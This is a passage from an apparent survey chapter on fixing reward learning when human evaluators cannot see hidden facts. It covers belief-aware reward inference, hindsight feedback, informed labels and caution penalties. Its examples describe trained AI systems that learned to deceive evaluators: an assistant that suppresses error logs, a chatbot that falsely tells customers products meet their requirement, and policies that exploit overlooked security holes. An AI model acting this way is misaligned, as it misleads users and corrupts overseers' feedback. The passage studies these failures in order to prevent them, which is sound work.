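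## What can be done about hidden state?

The corrections in the last section look for labels that the evaluator didn't intend. They don't help with the software assistant that hides its errors, because the evaluator who reads its log intends every label and would give the same one again. To fix this, a developer has to change how the learner interprets the labels, what the evaluator knows when giving them, or which comparisons the evaluator makes.

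### Crediting what the evaluator believed

Some evaluators thought the simulated robot hand described earlier had grasped an object when it was only hovering in front of it. A standard learner attributes their approval to the hovering. Lang and Forré point out that a learner given the evaluators' beliefs could attribute the approval to grasping instead, and then train a policy that grasps the object.

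Lang and colleagues turned this idea into a procedure. The learner proposes a return $\hat G(\tau)$ for every trajectory, averages these returns under the evaluator's belief $b$, and predicts choices from the averages:

$$\hat P(o_A \succ o_B) = \sigma\Big(\beta\Big[\sum_\tau b(\tau \mid o_A)\,\hat G(\tau) - \sum_\tau b(\tau \mid o_B)\,\hat G(\tau)\Big]\Big).$$

One approach adjusts the estimate $\hat G$ until the predictions match the evaluator's choices. It then trains the policy on $\hat G$ itself, which rewards the policy for what it did rather than for how its behavior looked to the evaluator.

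They tried this on the two installation examples with a simulated evaluator, and gave the learner the evaluator's exact belief and exact choice probabilities:

| Task | Chance of success | Evaluator's view of a silent log | Standard learning | Belief-aware learning | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 50% | 50% likely to hide a failure | Hide errors | Hide errors | Log errors |
| CUDA | 10% | 90% likely to hide a failure | Log errors | Stop after drivers | Stop after drivers |
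| NumPy | 50% | 90% likely to mean success | Skip NumPy | Normal logging | Normal logging |
| NumPy | 50% | 10% likely to mean success | Verbose logging | Normal logging | Normal logging |

Standard learning failed in all four settings, and belief-aware learning found the best action in three. The two NumPy results follow from the theory, because the feedback in that example leaves no ambiguity. In the CUDA example, a reward that favours suppressing errors can fit the feedback perfectly, and the learner learned such a reward in the first row. The second row had the same ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attribute its good result to luck.

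Outside such small examples, nobody could write down the belief that the procedure needs. A person who skims a log of several thousand lines doesn't assign a probability to every session that could have produced it, and two people may read the same log differently. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling what people expect about the few features that matter to the reward.

### Beliefs about features

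Lang and Forré (the paper is from 2025) worked out the theory for this. A trajectory $\tau$ contains each feature $\omega$ to some degree $\lambda_\omega(\tau)$. On seeing the observation $o$, the evaluator believes that the feature is present to degree $\epsilon_\omega(o)$. Each unit of the feature is worth $R_\omega$, so

$$G(\tau) = \sum_\omega \lambda_\omega(\tau)\,R_\omega, \qquad G_{\text{obs}}(o) = \sum_\omega \epsilon_\omega(o)\,R_\omega.$$

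Because both sums have the same weights $R_\omega$, the learner can fit the weights to the feedback using the believed features, then apply them to the actual features.

One of their examples is a reviewer who judges programs by validity, simplicity, syntax errors and security holes. Suppose validity adds 1 point and a security hole subtracts 10, and two valid programs contain the same hole. The reviewer spots it in one, which scores −9, and misses it in the other, which scores 1. A learner that assumes the reviewer noticed both holes has conflicting scores for identical features, so its best prediction is −4 for each. A learner that models the oversight infers the correct penalty and values both programs at −9, even though the reviewer gave one of them a 1.

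If the reviewer had missed every hole, the feedback would contain no information about holes. A reward function that scores the policy higher for adding them would fit the feedback as well as the true one.

Lang and Forré call a belief model complete when the feedback leaves no ambiguity about the return. This holds if the actual features of every possible trajectory are a weighted combination of the features that the evaluator believed were present in the observations. So evaluators can sometimes overlook a harmful feature, as long as they don't overlook it every time.

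A complete model can need very little feedback. In another of their examples, a child called Alice scores four stories, and the learner knows what she noticed in each:

| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear plot | Scariness | Moral lessons | Alice's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Stories 2 and 4 together imply that a non-linear plot is worth 2 and a moral lesson is worth −1. It then follows from story 3 that scariness is worth 1, and from story 1 that rule-breaking is worth −2. Prior knowledge can replace a story. If the learner already knew that children like scary stories exactly as much as they dislike moral lessons, it would not need story 3.

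### When nobody knows the evaluator's features

The learner in these examples has a full list of the evaluator's features and knows how the evaluator interpreted each observation. Lang and Forré relax this requirement by using a substitute belief model that covers the true one, meaning that it can reproduce every combination of returns and feedback the true model allows. They prove that if the substitute is also complete, any reward in it that fits the feedback gives the true returns. However, a more flexible substitute may leave more ambiguity than the true model, but never less.

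They illustrate this with a hand and a button on a grid of four squares. Pressing earns a point when the hand is over the button. The evaluator looks from below and sees only which column each one is in. The evaluator cares about where the hand is relative to the button, whereas the learner's model has a separate reward for every arrangement. The learner's model covers the evaluator's, but it is complete only if the learner assumes that rotating or reflecting the grid doesn't change the reward. Without that assumption, a reward could favour one arrangement and penalise its mirror image without changing the evaluator's feedback.

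For realistic tasks, Lang and Forré propose building the substitute from foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots:

1. Feed complete trajectories into a capable model and treat its internal activations as the actual features.
2. Feed the evaluator's observations into a version of the model that understands them as the evaluator would, and treat those activations as the believed features.
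3. Fit one weight per activation so that the weighted sum of the believed features matches the feedback.
4. Apply the same weights to the activations from step 1, and train the policy on the result.

They report no experiments with it. The hope that it will work is based on research that found many human concepts as simple linear patterns in language models' activations. Step 2 is the weakest part. If the evaluator lacks information but not skill, the same model is enough, as long as it reads only what the evaluator saw. In the CUDA example, it could learn that errors are bad from logs where they weren't hidden, and later apply that to the errors in the complete record.

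If the evaluator lacks skill, the model has to miss what the evaluator misses. Lang and Forré suggest prompting it to think like a typical evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable version from its training. But a model's activations can contain a fact that its output contradicts, and researchers have used this to build lie detectors for language models. A model that imitates a careless reviewer might still represent the security hole internally. The learner would then infer that the reviewer saw the hole and didn't mind.

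### Showing the evaluator more

Where possible, it is simpler to show evaluators the information they are missing. A log that the assistant can't edit would solve the problem in the CUDA example, much as the extra visual cues did for the robot hand. This stops working when the record is too long to read or too hard to judge. For example, Wen and colleagues gave their evaluators the whole passage but only three minutes to use it.

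The evaluator could also ask the policy what happened. Lang and colleagues list this as a research direction, but describe eliciting a model's knowledge as an unsolved problem. Doing so requires a way to read the model's beliefs and translate them into human concepts. If the policy has learned to give an answer because evaluators like it, that answer would be no better evidence than the edited log.

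Other AI systems can help with the checking. In a 2022 experiment covered in Lang and Forré's survey, critiques written by a language model helped people find flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed. But the evaluator then has to decide whether to trust the critic. One response is debate, where two models argue against each other in front of a judge. In studies from 2024, making the debaters more persuasive made judges better at identifying the truth. Wen and colleagues found the opposite that year, but their model argued for its own answer without an opponent. Debate doesn't help when neither model knows the relevant fact or can prove it to the judge.

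### Judging after the outcome is known

Some hidden facts come out later. A shopper may be pleased with a chatbot's advice and then discover that the television lacks the feature they asked for. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that people who rate advice immediately are rating their prediction of how it will turn out, which the chatbot can influence. They propose showing evaluators what happened next before asking for a judgement. They simulate these outcomes because waiting for real ones would be slow and sometimes harmful.

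In their main experiment, a chatbot could see the features of three products, but the customer couldn't. The customer had a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and could buy one product or none. True utility was 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying an unsuitable product, and, for a suitable one, the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and the judge and simulated the outcomes. Its comparisons provided 10,000 training labels.

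The chatbot was Llama-2-7B, a model from 2023, trained by reinforcement learning on a reward model. Satisfaction and utility both run from −1 to 1:

| When the judge compared the conversations | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After an outcome simulated by the larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

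A utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something unsuitable, yet they were almost perfectly satisfied at the time. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two products had 8K resolution when none did, whereas the version trained with hindsight said that no product met the requirement.

The last row of the table is surprising because the smaller model was worse at simulating outcomes. Liang and colleagues' explanation is that the simulation doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the customer. The chatbot therefore can't raise its reward by distorting the prediction, even if the prediction is poor. An error that affected every simulation in the same way would still distort the reward.

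They also ran a study with 200 people. Half used a chatbot trained on immediate feedback, and half used one trained with hindsight. Both chatbots were versions of Llama-3-8B, a 2024 model.

| Measure | Immediate feedback | Hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the decision (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating once the outcome was known | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

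The ratings given right after the decision are almost the same, so a developer who collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the better chatbot. The effect also spread beyond shopping to a test of spotting made-up answers, where accuracy fell from 57% to 50% after training on immediate feedback but was 58% after training with hindsight.

How long the evaluator has to wait depends on how slowly the consequences arrive. Liang and colleagues prove that if the evaluator sees $N$ steps of the aftermath, the estimated difference between two policies is off by at most

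$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards between 0 and 1, this limit is 9 points at $N = 0$, 1.1 at $N = 20$ and 0.05 at $N = 50$. A security hole that nobody exploits for years would stay hidden at all three values of $N$.

Hindsight also shows only the results of the choice the person made. In the human study, people who bought something learned whether it met their requirement, but people who bought nothing learned nothing more. If a chatbot talked someone out of a good purchase, neither the later rating nor the utility score (0 for no purchase) would count that as a failure. Liang and colleagues expect a simple simulation to be inadequate for processes with many stages.

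### A few well-informed labels

Giving evaluators full information may be affordable for some comparisons even if it is too expensive for all. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) studies how to divide a fixed budget between labels of different quality. Lang and colleagues suggest applying this to hidden state by combining a few costly labels from evaluators who see everything with many cheap ones from evaluators who don't.

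The learner should know which labels come from evaluators with full access. In the CUDA example with 50% suspicion and a concealment penalty of 1 point, the evaluator rates a hidden failure at −2 and an honest one at −4, so at $\beta = 1$ they prefer the hidden failure 88% of the time. An evaluator with full access rates the hidden failure at −5 and prefers it only 27% of the time. If the learner pools all the labels, most of them favor the honest failure only if more than 62% come from fully informed evaluators. If it knows which labels are informed and relies on those for this comparison, even a modest number is enough to show that the honest failure is preferred.

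Labels from ordinary evaluators, who cannot see the hidden state, are still useful. Suppose outcomes $X$ and $Y$ look the same to these evaluators, who think them equally likely, but are actually worth 6 and 4. Ordinary comparisons with other outcomes show that $X$ and $Y$ average 5, but no number of them would reveal the gap of 2. A hundred comparisons between $X$ and $Y$ by informed evaluators would estimate that gap to within about 0.3.

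A small set of informed labels can still miss rare problems, just as a small test set can.

### Estimating how much the value varies

The remedies so far address facts that the evaluator lacks. When the learner lacks a fact about the evaluators, such as what each of them was asked to judge, it can at least estimate how much the missing fact matters. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning for this in 2023. The reward model predicts a range of values for each response in place of a single number. In the simplest version, it outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$, and predicts that $a$ beats $b$ with probability

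$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2 + s_b^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

The distributional model estimates the spread from how a response does against opponents of different quality. Suppose everybody values one opponent at −2 and another at 2. Response $A$ beats the weak one 98% of the time and the strong one 2% of the time, while response $B$ beats them 69% and 31% of the time. Both responses win half their comparisons, so an ordinary reward model scores them equally. The distributional model gives both a mean of 0, but a standard deviation of 1 for $A$ and 4 for $B$. A cautious policy could then maximise a low percentile instead of the mean, such as the 10th, which is −1.3 for $A$ and −5.1 for $B$.

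Siththaranjan and colleagues applied this to the HH-RLHF dataset, where some labels are for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. A detailed answer to a dangerous request scores well on helpfulness but badly on harmlessness, and pooling the labels hides this conflict. They link this hidden context to jailbreaks, prompts that get a chatbot to produce what its training was supposed to prevent. They conclude that the estimated spread can help detect such conflicts, and that a policy can use it to avoid responses whose worst case is bad.

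They don't establish when the estimated distribution is accurate, and there are reasons to doubt that it is. Careless labels on $B$ could produce the same win rates as real disagreement about it. In the earlier example where a minority valued an option at either 10 or 10,000, the labels were the same in both cases, so the estimated spread would be the same too. The 10th percentile also doesn't reflect severe harm that a response does to one person in twenty.

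### Collecting comparisons that separate the causes

A developer who controls the data collection can reduce the damage instead of only estimating it. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar regard random assignment of prompts to a representative group of people as the gold standard. In the earlier medical example, it would lower the measured preference for jargon on niche questions from 74% to the population's true 32%. But people would then judge answers to questions they never asked. Someone without medical training may not notice that a plain and friendly answer about a rare disease is wrong, so randomising the prompts can remove an error caused by a fact hidden from the learner but introduce one caused by a fact hidden from the evaluator.

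Recording who the evaluator is, or what they were trying to achieve, avoids this. The learner could then find that 80% of experts prefer jargon and 20% of other people do, without changing who asks what. This works even when few non-experts write niche questions. If they write 10% of them, 1,000 labels on niche questions include 100 from non-experts, and the estimate of that group's preference has a standard error of 4 percentage points. If non-experts write none, the learner has no data on what they prefer for those questions. Since users rarely state their objectives, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking for the reasons behind a choice, or inferring objectives from demographic details and past conversations.

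They also tried to solve the problem by redesigning the reward model. One part of the network turns the text into a set of features, and separate outputs predict the reward for each objective. A third part is trained to predict the evaluator's objective from the features, while the features are trained to make that prediction fail. This is meant to stop the model from using the type of prompt as a shortcut. The design helped on mismatched pairs only when the training data contained some. It may also discard useful information, because whether a prompt asks for something dangerous is both a clue to the objective and a legitimate reason to rate an answer lower.

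Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore put more weight on targeted comparisons, which vary one feature while holding others fixed. In their UltraFeedback experiment, truthfulness and instruction-following conflicted in only 14% of pairs when the correlation between them was 0.9. A developer who built every pair to contain that conflict would get about seven times as many informative labels from the same number of judgements. But someone has to think of the feature first, and rewriting a response to change one feature often changes others.

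Labelling the policy's own new behaviour doesn't require foresight. Tien and colleagues tried this in 2022, in what they call a preliminary exploration. In each of 50 rounds, they took 10 new trajectories from the current policy, used the true reward to label comparisons among them and with the older recordings, and trained the reward model and the policy a little further. Test error stayed very low, but the policies still performed poorly, even though the labels were perfect and the evaluator saw everything. A longer run or better-chosen comparisons might have worked, and Tien and colleagues still think such methods could alleviate some of the problems they found, though not those caused by missing inputs.

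### Caution as a fallback

If some error in the reward is unavoidable, the policy could be kept close to behaviour that evaluators have already judged. As described earlier, performance got worse when Tien and colleagues penalised unfamiliar behaviour. They trained the classifier behind the penalty in advance and didn't update it, so the policy could find new behaviour that the classifier wrongly labelled as familiar. Updating the classifier during training would fix that particular problem.

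For language models, developers usually penalise the KL divergence from the starting model, which needs no classifier. According to a formula that Aouad and colleagues derived in 2026, a limit of $K$ on the divergence also limits the gain in response quality to $\sqrt{2K}$ standard deviations. The limit applies equally to good and bad changes. If the starting model uses a trick 1% of the time, a divergence of only $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$ is enough for the policy to use it every time. A limit loose enough to allow a gain of 3.1 standard deviations therefore allows this too. A narrower penalty can push the policy from one shortcut to another, as Lamparth and colleagues showed in a 2026 experiment with a length penalty.

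Staying close to familiar behaviour doesn't help when the evaluator misjudges that behaviour. An alternative is to choose a policy that does reasonably well under every reward that fits the feedback. Lang and colleagues recommend research on such methods but don't develop one.

The example from the section on unlimited data shows how caution might work. Outcomes $X$ and $Y$ look the same and average 5, and $Z$ is worth 6. A learner that picks one compatible reward may aim for $X$ and get 0. A cautious learner aims for $Z$ and gets 6 whichever reward is true. If $Z$ were worth only 4, a cautious learner would produce $X$ and $Y$ equally often, which is worth 5 on average under every compatible reward.

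The value of any other mixture of $X$ and $Y$ has no lower bound, because values such as 1,005 and −995 also fit the feedback. But a learner that chooses $Z$ for its guarantee gives up 4 points if $X$ is really worth 10. Better information reduces this loss. If a few fully informed comparisons showed that $X$ and $Y$ differ by at most 2 points, neither could be worth more than 6, and choosing $Z$ would give up nothing.
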